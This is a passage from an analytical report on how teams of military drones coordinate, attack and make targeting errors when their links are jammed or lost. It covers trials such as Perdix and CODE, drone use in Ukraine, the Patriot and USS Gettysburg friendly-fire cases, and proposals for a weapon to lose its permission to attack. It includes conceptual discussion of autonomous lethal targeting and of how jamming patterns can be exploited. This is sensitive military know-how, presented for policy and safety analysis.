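|---|---|---|---|
| Ground photographed | Strips 1 and 2 | Strips 2 and 5 | Keep everything from both |
| Walker's last known position | Seen at 14:05 | Seen at 14:20 | Keep the later sighting |
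| Red jacket by the waterfall | Checked, only a tent | Sighted | Keep both and show the conflict |
| Who searches strip 4 | Drone 2 | Drone 5 | Plan again |

The first row is easy because a record that a photograph was taken never stops being true. Software engineers handle such records with conflict-free replicated data types. *Approaches to Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Almeida, 2023) surveys these. Copies that have received the same updates end up equivalent, whatever order the updates arrived in. Merging records this way also repairs the damage from lost completion messages, but it guarantees only that the drones agree. If the walker has entered strip 2 since it was photographed, all six drones will wrongly agree that it is empty.

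When robots hold different versions of a single value, such as the walker's position, they need a rule for choosing between them. *Buzz* (2015), a programming language for robot swarms, provides a shared table that updates itself after a disconnection. *Congestion and Scalability in Robot Swarms* (2023) explains that each entry in such a table carries a version number and the identity of the robot that last changed it. The more recent version replaces the older one. If two robots' changes conflict, Buzz by default keeps the entry from the robot with the higher identity number, and the robot whose change was discarded can run a function in response.

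"More recent" is misleading here because a version number counts changes, not time. Suppose the walker's position was at version 4 when the team split. The group at the head updates it three times by 14:05, reaching version 7, while the group at the foot updates it once, at 14:20, reaching version 5. When they reconnect, the whole team keeps version 7 and flies to that position, even though the version 5 sighting is 15 minutes newer. Comparing the times of the sightings would avoid this, if the robots' clocks agree. The rule for ties is also unreliable, since a robot's number has nothing to do with whether its information is right.

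Keeping the latest entry can also undo a correction. If one drone establishes at 14:10 that the red jacket is a tent, and another that hasn't heard reports a jacket at 14:15, the false report replaces the correction. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging AI agents' memories, identifies this weakness. *StateFuse* (2026), also for AI agents, keeps contradictory claims with their sources so that the decision-maker can see the conflict. Neither was designed for robots, but a drone that held both claims could fly back and look.

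Two groups of robots can't merge their plans by keeping everything in both, because plans that are sensible on their own can conflict. Both groups may have sent a drone to strip 4, or each may have left strip 6 to the other. The robots in *CoCoPlan* therefore share their current plans and future meetings before they replan together.

That works if everyone is present. When two robots in *MoRoCo* agree on a change that affects an absent third, one of them first keeps its old appointment with the third and delivers the new plan there. The old plan stays in force until everyone who depends on it has heard about the change. Groups that have no appointment can try to predict each other's movements, as in *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), which deals with teams split in two by new obstacles.

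Orders need more care than either records or plans. If the operator told one group at 14:00 to search the ridge and the other at 14:15 to come home, the later order should apply to both, even if a drone received the earlier one last. An order that expired while the link was down should stay expired when the link returns, especially if it gave permission to use a weapon. The link may also fail again halfway through the exchange, so, like the generals on their hills, neither group can be sure what the other has received. One may have switched to the new plan while the other is still following the old one, so the new plan should be safe to follow even if only half the team has it.

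## What have military trials and combat shown?

Most of the experiments described so far took place in simulation. Armed forces have flown drone teams on test ranges for more than a decade, and in Ukraine both sides fly drones despite daily jamming. Those conditions are harder than simulation, but most of the evidence comes from the people who built or used the drones, and they publish few numbers.

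### Tests from 2016 to 2026

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighter jets released 103 small drones called Perdix over China Lake, California. The US Department of Defense announced three months later that the drones had made decisions collectively, flown in an adaptive formation and shown "self-healing", which presumably means that they closed the gap when a drone dropped out. The *Perdix Fact Sheet*, from the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which ran the project, explains that operators chose "plays", such as watching a field, and the drones decided how to carry them out. The drones couldn't change the play, so the operators knew roughly what to expect.

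Perdix had no leader whose loss could stop the group. But every drone communicated with every other, 5,253 pairs in all. Neither document mentions jamming or how many drones collided or lost contact. The test showed that about a hundred drones could survive a launch at Mach 0.6 and then coordinate over working links. It did not show how well they would coordinate if communications were poor.

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme addressed bad communication links. Before CODE, according to DARPA (2019), a military drone that lost contact with its operator went back to its last programmed mission, much like the "continue" setting on a small drone's autopilot. CODE drones were meant to share what they found and redivide the work.

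DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander set the objectives. The testers then cut or degraded communications and satellite navigation for long periods while the drones searched for targets behind a simulated air defence. Some targets appeared without warning. In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six real aircraft flew four runs alongside up to 14 virtual ones.

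DARPA reported that the drones achieved their objectives, but not how many targets they found or missed, or how they would have done under the old rule. The drones also seem to have kept exchanging a little data with each other, so the tests are better evidence about losing the operator link than about losing the inter-robot link. The real aircraft flew at about a tenth of the speed of those the software was meant for. The testers scaled the virtual threats down to match, but radio delays don't shrink with the aircraft's speed, so a position report one second old would be ten times as far off on the faster aircraft.

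The newest of these trials tested ways for drones to avoid jammers and other hostile transmitters before they do harm. In March 2026, the US defence company L3Harris (2026) announced a simulation, run partly on real hardware, in which several drones combined their detections into one map of radio emissions. Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, then picked safe areas to fly through. A live flight followed in July. L3Harris (2026) reports that drones on a test range detected and classified unknown emitters and shared the data, and that Hivemind rerouted the drones behind them without human input.

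This is replanning, which helps when a team's first drone can warn the rest, but the warning also has to travel over a link. If jamming silences the first drone, the others can tell only that it has gone quiet. L3Harris does not give the number of aircraft, emitters or missed detections, and does not mention anyone jamming the link that carried the warnings.

### What jamming did to drones in Ukraine

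Many of the drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by live video. They tend to lose the link to the pilot during the final approach to the target. Suppose a jammer is beside the target and the pilot is 10 kilometres away. As the drone's distance from the target falls from 1 kilometre to 100 metres, the pilot's signal hardly changes, but the jammer's becomes 100 times stronger, because in open air received power is inversely proportional to the square of distance. The drone is also descending, so trees and hills start to block the pilot's signal.

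Radio jamming has no effect on fibre-optic drones, which carry video and commands through a thin glass cable that unspools as they fly. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* relays Ukrainian military reports from early 2026 that Russian forces used such drones as "sleepers", which lay beside supply routes until a vehicle approached. The cable limits the drone's range and does not connect it to other drones.

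The other answer is terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone to a chosen target over the last part of its flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former operator, described it in a Business Insider interview relayed by 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). The operator finds and marks the target, then the software tracks it and corrects the drone's course until impact, even if the video and the command link both fail. Even without jamming, the Hornet, a one-way attack drone linked to its operator by satellite, can lose the signal when it dives steeply.

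Drones also needed a way to navigate without satellite signals. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites a Ukrainian ministry's account of drones that compare the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite pictures to work out where they are.

Terminal guidance reached short-range FPV drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to the defence newsletter Trench Art. A source told the defence publisher Janes (2026) that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months and that most of their strikes used AI guidance.

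None of this requires drones to coordinate, and it leaves most decisions with people. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that drones on both sides still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* called the result "task-level autonomy". That division of work may be changing, though. Janes says the Hornet's tracking system can detect, track and engage targets autonomously, whereas Zhluktenko says the operator makes the final choice. Both can be true if the software can do more than units allow.

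### How often the drones hit

The most useful published comparison is in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from the US think tank CSIS. It gives hit rates of about 10% to 20% for drones without autonomous navigation, which here includes terminal guidance, and 70% to 80% for drones with it. At those rates, a unit uses five to ten drones for each hit without autonomous navigation and fewer than two with it.

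A jump that large is plausible if most failures happen in the last few seconds. In a hypothetical attack, a unit launches 100 drones, and 80 get close enough for their pilots to pick a target. Jamming then cuts off 60 from their pilots on the final approach, and 90% of the drones still steered by a pilot or by software hit their targets. That gives 18 hits without terminal guidance and 72 with it. The 20 drones that never got near a target are lost either way, so the software helps little where jamming reaches far out from the front line.

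Still, nobody ran a controlled trial. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that Ukraine had bought roughly 10,000 AI-guided drones at the time, about 0.5% of its purchases. Units may well have given such scarce drones to their best pilots or saved them for targets the software could track easily. The article also says the guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit, but that estimate comes from Kateryna Bondar, the analyst behind the CSIS figures, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

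Later figures can't be used to calculate a hit rate. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, mentions 130 strikes, assessed by analysts, that mid-range drones made on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. The Hornet figure works out at more than 3,300 launches a month, and 130 strikes would be about 4% of that. But the launches came later than the strikes, the source described their targets as inside Russia, and analysts can count only the strikes they have some record of. The true rate could be many times higher.

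Ukraine's buying plans may be better evidence than any of these percentages. Bondar estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance. An army short of money wouldn't plan that if the software made no difference, but the plan would make sense at a hit rate of either 40% or 80%.

### Swarmer, Pasika and V2U

Once software can fly drones the last stretch to the target, one person can direct several at once, and the drones can coordinate their attacks. The fullest account of a group system in combat concerns software from the company Swarmer. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a newsletter article that summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical team of one scout and two bombers. An operator sets the search zone, marks a target in the scout's video and orders the strike. The drones then determine which bomber attacks first, and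 when, based on their distance to the target, battery levels and remaining bombs.

This is the kind of task allocation that Lott and Honary simulated, with two bidders and a person choosing the job. *Drone Swarms Go to War* explains that the operator can transmit to the drones only once a minute, which gives an opponent fewer transmissions to interfere with. However, an order to abort may have to wait most of a minute. The drones keep attacking until they recognise that the target is destroyed, so the software has to judge damage as well as steer.

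An officer told the Journal that one unit had used the system more than 100 times. The company has tested it with up to 25 drones, was preparing a test with 100, and designed the software for as many as 690. Only the three-drone team has a combat record, and its crew consists of an operator, a planner and a navigator.

Pasika, a system from the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, coordinates drones mainly while they wait to attack. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article reprinted from The Economist, describes FPV drones that fly themselves to an agreed area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator tells them which targets to strike. A National Guard operator credits Pasika with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for drones sent one at a time. Its weak point is presumably the strike order,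 because a drone that can't receive it has no target. The article doesn't describe what the drone does in that case.

Russia's V2U attack drones coordinate by colour instead of radio. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in a queue for targets. The red drone might take the most important target, the orange drone the second most important, and so on. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. A jammer can't interfere with this because the drones send no signals.

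Smoke or a turn at the wrong moment can make one drone lose sight of another. Suppose red, orange and yellow drones are approaching three vehicles, and the orange drone loses sight of the red one, which is still on course for the first vehicle. The orange drone may then switch to the first vehicle as well. The yellow drone moves up to the second, and no drone attacks the third. The two drones with the hut and the bridge made a similar mistake after a lost bid. How often this happens in combat is unknown, and the description of the V2U comes entirely from one article.

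### The Chinese algorithm with a 100% score

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a drone swarm algorithm entirely in simulation in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*. In June 2026, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers had built the algorithm and that it kept hunting despite jamming and destroyed every target. Each drone follows a learned policy and keeps its own map of nearby drones, moving targets and areas to search. It uses a memory to fill in missing information about teammates and targets that have dropped out of contact. The policy chooses between searching and attacking, then picks a target and the amount of ammunition.

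IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns* describes a set-up of 10 drones in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres. World Journal's *中無人機精進「團滅」敵方 6.6毫秒決策、殺傷率100%*, which relays a South China Morning Post report, says the drones destroyed 100% of their targets but succeeded in 96% of missions. Other coverage did not separate these two measures. World Journal attributes the 100% figure to the full paper, and the figure does not appear in the study's abstract.

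Those two numbers are consistent only if success requires something besides destroying the targets, such as finishing before the fuel runs out, or if the numbers come from different sets of runs. Either way, 100% is the share of simulated targets that simulated drones destroyed, not a hit rate against real vehicles. It also doesn't measure mistakes in identification, because the simulation's targets are targets by definition and the abstract mentions no decoys or civilians.

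In the test most relevant to lost communications, Zhang and colleagues made the drones' radio range extremely short, and the drones still succeeded in 94% of missions, down from 96%. This small drop could mean that the memory works well, or that the task needed little communication to begin with, as in Jiang's simulation. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method completed 37.14% more tasks than traditional rule-based methods, which matches an increase from 70% to 96%. The older methods therefore probably succeeded 70% of the time, which is respectable, although the coverage presented them as obsolete.

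A short radio range also differs from jamming because the drones can fly back into range. According to World Journal, the researchers plan to study interrupted links, delayed messages and damaged data next. DroneXL, a drone news site, was right to urge heavy scepticism about the perfect score while taking the work's aim seriously.

### How much of a "swarm" coordinates

The word covers groups with very little in common.

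| Group | Number of drones | What the drones settle among themselves | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix | 103 | Formation, and how to carry out a play | The play |
| CODE | 6 real, up to 24 virtual | Who searches for and attacks what | The objectives |
| Swarmer | Usually 3 | Which bomber attacks first, and when | The zone, the target and the order to strike |
| Pasika | Not published | Something about flying and waiting, by radio | The area and the targets |
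| V2U | Not published | Whether to take over from the drone ahead | The order of targets |
| Operation Spiderweb | 117 | Apparently nothing | Routes and targets |

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases in Operation Spiderweb, using drones that trucks had carried close to their targets. 24 Канал reports that drones which lost their signal continued along programmed routes and hit the targets chosen for them. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, calls the attack swarm-like. But each drone had its own task, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that one would have changed course because another had crashed.

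Perdix is the only entry that is clearly a swarm in the strict sense, and it was never used in combat. Swarmer's drones coordinate, but three drones that divide up an attack are a small multi-robot team rather than a swarm. In combat, then, most of what people call a swarm is several drones controlled by one crew, with separate tasks and some shared rules about timing and order. RUSI largely agrees. It prefers the term "single operator, multi-platform" and found no use of swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine.

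*Drone Swarms Go to War* calls autonomous swarms a "battlefield staple", but RUSI's view fits the numbers better. A hundred missions with three drones each come to 300 drones. If the Janes source is right, Ukraine launched more than that of one model, the Hornet, every three days on average.

Many drones flying at once are not necessarily a swarm. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front in March 2026, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but several hundred pilots following a schedule could have done the same. Some Ukrainian analysts in that article think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, mainly because a mesh network that large is hard to build. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) describes an article in which the Chinese state-owned manufacturer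 CETC warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

### What the published accounts leave out

In January 2026, the US Department of War released a video of several FPV drones hitting targets in quick succession, using software called Nemyx from the company Auterion. If one drone is lost, another is supposed to take over its target. The video is good evidence that this can work, but almost no evidence of how often it does. Ten clips of successful hits could come from 50 launches at a 20% hit rate or from 12 or 13 launches at 80%, and viewers couldn't tell which from the finished video.

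Terminal guidance matters most when the video link has failed, but then the pilot can't see what the drone hit. Somebody has to check with a second drone, or count the attack as a success or a failure without knowing. Even a pilot with a good view may be unsure what the drone hit. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a Reuters interview with a pilot who was certain that he couldn't have reached his target, some 20 kilometres away, without AI guidance, but the article describes that target as what appeared to be a Russian tank.

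Some unflattering accounts exist, but they usually come from individuals who have left the front. Trench Art describes a former operator named Jajcay who became disillusioned, in large part because of jamming, and says he was right at the time. Armies don't want opponents to know which kind of jamming works, and companies don't want their customers to know.

The military accounts here are all far less detailed than the civilian record. After the Docklands show, for example, investigators published how many drones went into the harbour, when the ground station lost contact with the others and what the pilot's screen displayed. The military accounts, which come from makers, soldiers and outside analysts, are consistent enough to establish that a drone can finish an attack after its operator link fails, but they don't show how often it hits the wrong vehicle, because a count of hits can include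 those mistakes.

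## What targeting errors can follow from lost contact?

A drone that finishes an attack without its operator is acting on an approval that may be minutes old. If the situation has changed since the approval, the drone can hit something nobody would now agree to attack, even if its navigation and steering work perfectly.

### One strike, from approval to impact

Suppose an operator watching a scout drone's video sees an enemy fuel truck parked beside a barn and approves an attack on it. The attack drone is 9 kilometres away and flies at 30 metres per second, so it needs five minutes to arrive. After two minutes, it loses its link to the operator. The drone keeps flying towards the stored coordinates. For the last 600 metres, its terminal guidance searches for a fuel truck and steers towards it.

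The approval can stop matching the facts in several ways before impact.

| What happens after the approval | What could still stop the attack |
|---|---|
| The truck drives away | The camera, if the software gives up at an empty yard |
| A milk tanker parks in the truck's place | The camera, if the software can tell the two apart |
| A family arrives at the barn | The camera, if the software looks for people as well as trucks |
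| The truck's crew surrenders | Very little, since the software would have to recognise a surrender from the air |
| Friendly soldiers capture the truck | An identification signal, if the soldiers have a transmitter and it works |
| The commander cancels the attack | Only a time limit that somebody set before launch |

If the truck has gone, the drone can give up or search for it, but the search area grows quickly with time. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes two American weapons designed to search. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s flew to a ship's estimated position. If it found nothing there, it searched the area the ship could have reached at top speed since the launch. A later weapon, LOCAAS, could hunt for missile launchers over about 160 square kilometres. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders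 never fielded it because they feared it would attack the wrong things, especially on long searches over large areas. Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, notes that a data link could have solved this problem but would have added cost and new vulnerabilities.

Long searches are risky even with good recognition software. If the software correctly rejects 98% of wrong vehicles, a drone that passes one wrong vehicle before finding its target has a 2% chance of attacking that wrong vehicle. A drone that passes 20 has a 33% chance of attacking one of them, assuming the errors are independent.

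Friendly forces can also move into a target area without the attacker knowing. In March 2003, an American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a company of US Marines at An Nasiriyah in Iraq. The U.S. Air Force's *Friendly fire investigation findings released* (2004) lists poor communications links and a changing battle plan among the causes, and reports that the pilots acted appropriately on the information they had. The pilots were flying over the battlefield, so even an attacker close to a target may not know who is there.

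### When a single weapon is wrong

A weapon that loses contact can attack the wrong target or continue an attack that should stop. Several official inquiries show how both errors happen, but they concern air-defence crews who fired at friendly aircraft, and none involves a drone that lost its link in flight.

The clearest case of wrong identification occurred over Kuwait on 22 March 2003, when a US Patriot battery, which fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles, shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, the Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles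 from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado also failed to answer an electronic identification request, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments didn't show. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

Missing communications equipment contributed to the mistake. The battery's equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery. The inquiry concluded that a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. The Cove, an Australian Army website, adds that the Tornado was flying with a second aircraft whose identification system worked. The missing equipment may also have made it harder for the battery to receive one set of identification codes. But the computer misidentified the Tornado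 because of its classification criteria and because the aircraft sent no identification signal. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F fighter in the Red Sea, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed a second one about a minute later. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy inquiry, which found that people on the ship ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. A working link can help abort an attack only if somebody notices the error and gives the order before the weapon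 arrives.

The wrong identification that night also involved a communications problem. Link 16, the network American ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities, was down for about three hours but came back more than two hours before the shooting. The ship's electronic identification system was also faulty. The inquiry blamed distraction and a false belief that both systems were working properly. Observers on the ship also thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

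U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident to poor joint training, backup and cohesion, and doesn't mention Link 16. Poor preparation and Link 16 faults could both have contributed, since a better-prepared crew might have noticed the faults. The inquiry held the ship's captain responsible and concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available.

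### When a group is wrong together

When several weapons lose contact with each other, too many may attack the same target. Two drones that do not receive each other's bids may both choose the fuel truck, just as the two search drones both chose the hut. The second drone then arrives at a burning wreck that its software may no longer recognise as a truck. If it searches for another target, it may find an ambulance that has come for the wounded. The same could happen if a drone wrongly classifies a teammate's strike as a miss, as Russia's colour-coded V2U drones might.

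One robot's mistake can also spread to the rest of the group. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be military or civilian, and the recognition software reports "military" nine times as often for military vehicles as for civilian ones. After one such report, the chance that the vehicle is military is 90%. Three independent reports raise the odds to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if drones B and C are only repeating what drone A reported, the chance is still 90%. In a network where robots pass on each other's messages, a drone can easily receive one sighting by three routes. Unless each report identifies the sensor it came from, the drone will count the same evidence three times.

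False agreement between two batteries played a part in the second Patriot incident, on 2 April 2003, when missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which recorded it as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The agreement made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real and directly threatened American forces.

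In this case, the links were working and carried the error. The second battery had its own radar and wasn't just repeating the first report, but two radars of the same type can be wrong for the same reason. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

Accounts of the order to fire differ. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley, an Army psychologist who led a later study of the Patriot incidents, describes a misunderstanding. After the loss of the Tornado, units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that people could check before anything fired. An officer who wanted only to prepare the launchers gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. If Hawley is right, the order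 arrived intact but had an effect its sender didn't intend. An operator who reconnects with a drone after a long silence could make a similar mistake by sending a command without knowing the drone's current mode.

### The same fault in every copy

Drones that run the same software can make the same mistake without exchanging any messages. Suppose each of three drones has a 5% chance of mistaking a milk tanker for a fuel truck, and the group attacks only if at least two of them identify it as a fuel truck. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

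3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

Now suppose that 4% of milk tankers have a shape or colour that makes every copy of the software misidentify them, and that each drone makes separate mistakes on about 1% of the rest. Each drone is still wrong about 5% of the time, but the vote hardly helps.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| A particular drone is wrong | 5% | 5% |
| At least two of three are wrong | 0.7% | 4.0% |
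| All three are wrong | 0.01% | 4.0% |

Adding more drones with the same software can't reduce the figures in the second column below 4%. Adding a different kind of sensor might, if it isn't fooled by the same things as the camera.

Shared faults are also easy to miss in testing. Imagine 100 drones that each encounter one milk tanker a day. With independent errors at a rate of 5%, they make about five mistakes on a typical day. If the software instead fails only in a certain light, which occurs on one day in 20, they make no mistakes on most days and 100 on the day with that light. The average is the same, but in the second case a tester who flew on ten random days would have a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes.

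The Gettysburg's identification system seems to have had a shared fault of this kind. A Navy officer quoted by The War Zone said the problem was "across the board" and not limited to cruisers, and that the Navy was working with industry to fix the software.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that several tests had also shown the Patriot misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that the Army had neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. In 2003, two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The system need not have been very inaccurate to produce that rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, counted some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. A fatal error on one flight in 20,000 would produce about two wrong engagements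 alongside the nine correct ones.

The Defense Science Board also found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, in some cases with only a weak connection to its headquarters. It recommended better information sharing and more human control over firing. Human control depends on shared information, because an operator who sees only what the computer displays has little basis for overruling it.

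### Losing and regaining permission to fire

A designer can try to prevent some of these errors by making the weapon's permission to attack depend on current evidence. In an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli argues that every autonomous weapon has a permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out without new human input. He says the weapon should lose permission to attack as soon as evidence that permission depends on fails, and regain it only after good evidence has persisted for some time, an independent source has confirmed the evidence, or an operator has given fresh approval.

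The rule is asymmetric because regaining permission too early can cause irreversible harm. The weapon may kill the wrong people, whereas it may miss a target if it loses permission unnecessarily.

Oktenli compares the rule to hysteresis, which engineers use to stop machines switching rapidly on and off. A heater with a single threshold of 20 degrees would keep switching as the temperature wavered around 20. If it switches on at 19 and off at 21, small changes around 20 don't make it switch. Similarly, a weapon could lose permission when its confidence in the target falls below 70% and become eligible to regain it only above 90%. The Simplex controllers described earlier use the same idea.

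Separate thresholds aren't enough against a jammer, because a link or satellite signal can go from useless to perfect the moment the jamming stops. The weapon also needs a waiting time. The table shows how long the weapon would have permission to attack each minute under two jamming patterns, if every burst removed that permission.

| Jamming pattern | Permission returns at once | After 2 clear seconds | After 10 clear seconds |
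|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds on, 3 off | 36 s, in 12 periods | 12 s, in 12 periods | Never |
| 1 second on, 9 off | 54 s, in 6 periods | 42 s, in 6 periods | Never |

In the first two columns of results, permission to attack repeatedly switches on and off. This is dangerous because a weapon can commit to an attack during a single short period of permission, and an opponent who is jamming the link chooses when those periods occur. The opponent could jam while a real launcher is in view and stop when the drone's camera is pointing at a decoy or a bus.

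A waiting time doesn't help if the weapon is checking the wrong evidence. When the drone heading for the barn regains its link, that shows only that the radio works again, not that the truck is still there. Oktenli therefore proposes tying each permission to the evidence that justified it, such as the target track, the position fix and the software version. If any of these changes before the attack, the permission no longer applies. The milk tanker would then need its own approval, provided the software detected that the vehicle had changed.

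The requirement for independent evidence also applies within a group. Three drones with the same recognition software and similar camera angles shouldn't count as three independent sources, and neither should a single sighting that reaches a drone through three teammates.

### Does a cautious weapon reward the jammer?

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule can protect a target by jamming. Oktenli replies that a weapon that kept full permission would still be jammed, and would attack on worse evidence. He also proposes that the weapon lose only the permissions that depend on the evidence it has lost. It might still navigate, track the target, relay data or return to an agreed area. It could also still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

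That reply works well for a reusable drone. If it can't attack the fuel truck, it can photograph the yard and deliver the pictures when it regains contact. The reply is much less convincing for a small one-way attack drone with a few minutes of battery left. Keeping the truck in view is of little use if the drone crashes before anybody can approve the attack, because the enemy has then succeeded in protecting the truck.

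The waiting time also lets the enemy protect itself with less jamming. Under the ten-second rule in the table, the jammer has to transmit for only one second in ten to keep the weapon from ever attacking. Oktenli points out that intermittent jamming can also be harder to locate than continuous jamming. A shorter wait would make this protection more difficult but would bring back the flicker. No waiting time avoids this trade-off, so designers need evidence the jammer can't control, such as readings from a second type of sensor.

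In air defence, even a short wait may be too long. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that more people may die in a mass drone attack if a person must approve every shot than if a supervised system fires under preset rules. Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system needs a different recovery rule from a weapon circling near civilians. But a short delay can be valuable in air defence too. In the Tornado case, it would probably have given the system time to correct itself.

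Oktenli's article makes an argument but reports no tests. It doesn't estimate how many wrong attacks the rule would prevent or how many legitimate ones it would stop, and both numbers probably vary a lot between weapons.

### Can the weapon see more than its operator?

The opposing argument is that a weapon's own sensors may be the best safeguard. When the drone reaches the barn, the operator's last picture is three minutes old, but the drone's camera has a current view of the yard. Even with a working link, the operator's video arrives slightly late and may be blurred.

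Work argues that once a person has ordered a lawful attack on a target or a specific group of targets, the weapon may complete it without further supervision. He expects better recognition software to reduce mistakes, and cites an analysis that found misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. Human operators made most of those errors. But people presumably also made nearly all of the identifications, so they would account for most of the errors even if software were less accurate.

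The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) calls human approval of every strike "effectively dead" after the war in Ukraine. It proposes that commanders instead take responsibility for choosing the weapon's program and marking on a map where it may operate. But a map can go out of date just as approval of a single target can, for example if refugees enter the marked area after the link fails.

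After contact is lost, a weapon's camera may provide newer information than its operator had when ordering the attack. This helps with things the camera can see and the software can recognise, such as an empty yard, but not with a cancelled order, and probably not with a surrender. Newer information is also a much better reason to let the software call off an attack than to let it choose a new target. If the software wrongly rejects the assigned target, such as a fuel truck, the attack fails, but if it wrongly accepts a replacement, it may kill people whom nobody decided to attack.

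Suppose 100 attack drones lose their links, and ten of the approvals are no longer valid when the drones arrive. The change is visible to the camera in five of those ten cases. The onboard check passes 80% of scenes that look unchanged and 20% of those that have visibly changed.

| Rule after the link fails | Valid attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 90 | 10 |
| Continue if the onboard check passes | 72 | 5 |
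| Always stop | 0 | 0 |

The check halves the number of wrong attacks in this invented example, and four of the remaining five involve changes the camera couldn't see. With different numbers, the check might prevent almost all the errors or hardly any.

To measure those numbers fairly, testers could stage each change from the fuel-truck example and give the same scenes to operators with a good link, operators with a delayed link, and software with no link. They would have to count both wrong attacks and missed legitimate ones, because a system that never attacks would make no wrong attacks. The scenes should include decoys and civilian vehicles chosen by people trying to fool the software. Testers should also record whether different copies of the software fail on the same scenes. If the software made no wrong attacks in 300 varied scenes of one kind, its rate of wrong attacks for that kind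 would probably be below 1%, but only under conditions like those in the trial.

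## What do law and military policy require of a weapon that loses contact?

The law of war requires people to attack only lawful targets and to stop an attack once they learn that it would be unlawful, but it has no rule about radio links. US policy has included a clause on lost communications since 2012, but in June 2026 the White House ordered a revision of the document that contains it.

### The duty to cancel an attack

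Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises three duties that protect civilians in war. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks likely to harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain. Precaution requires attackers to take every feasible step to protect civilians.

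The detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel never ratified it. However, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regards these duties as customary law, which binds every state.

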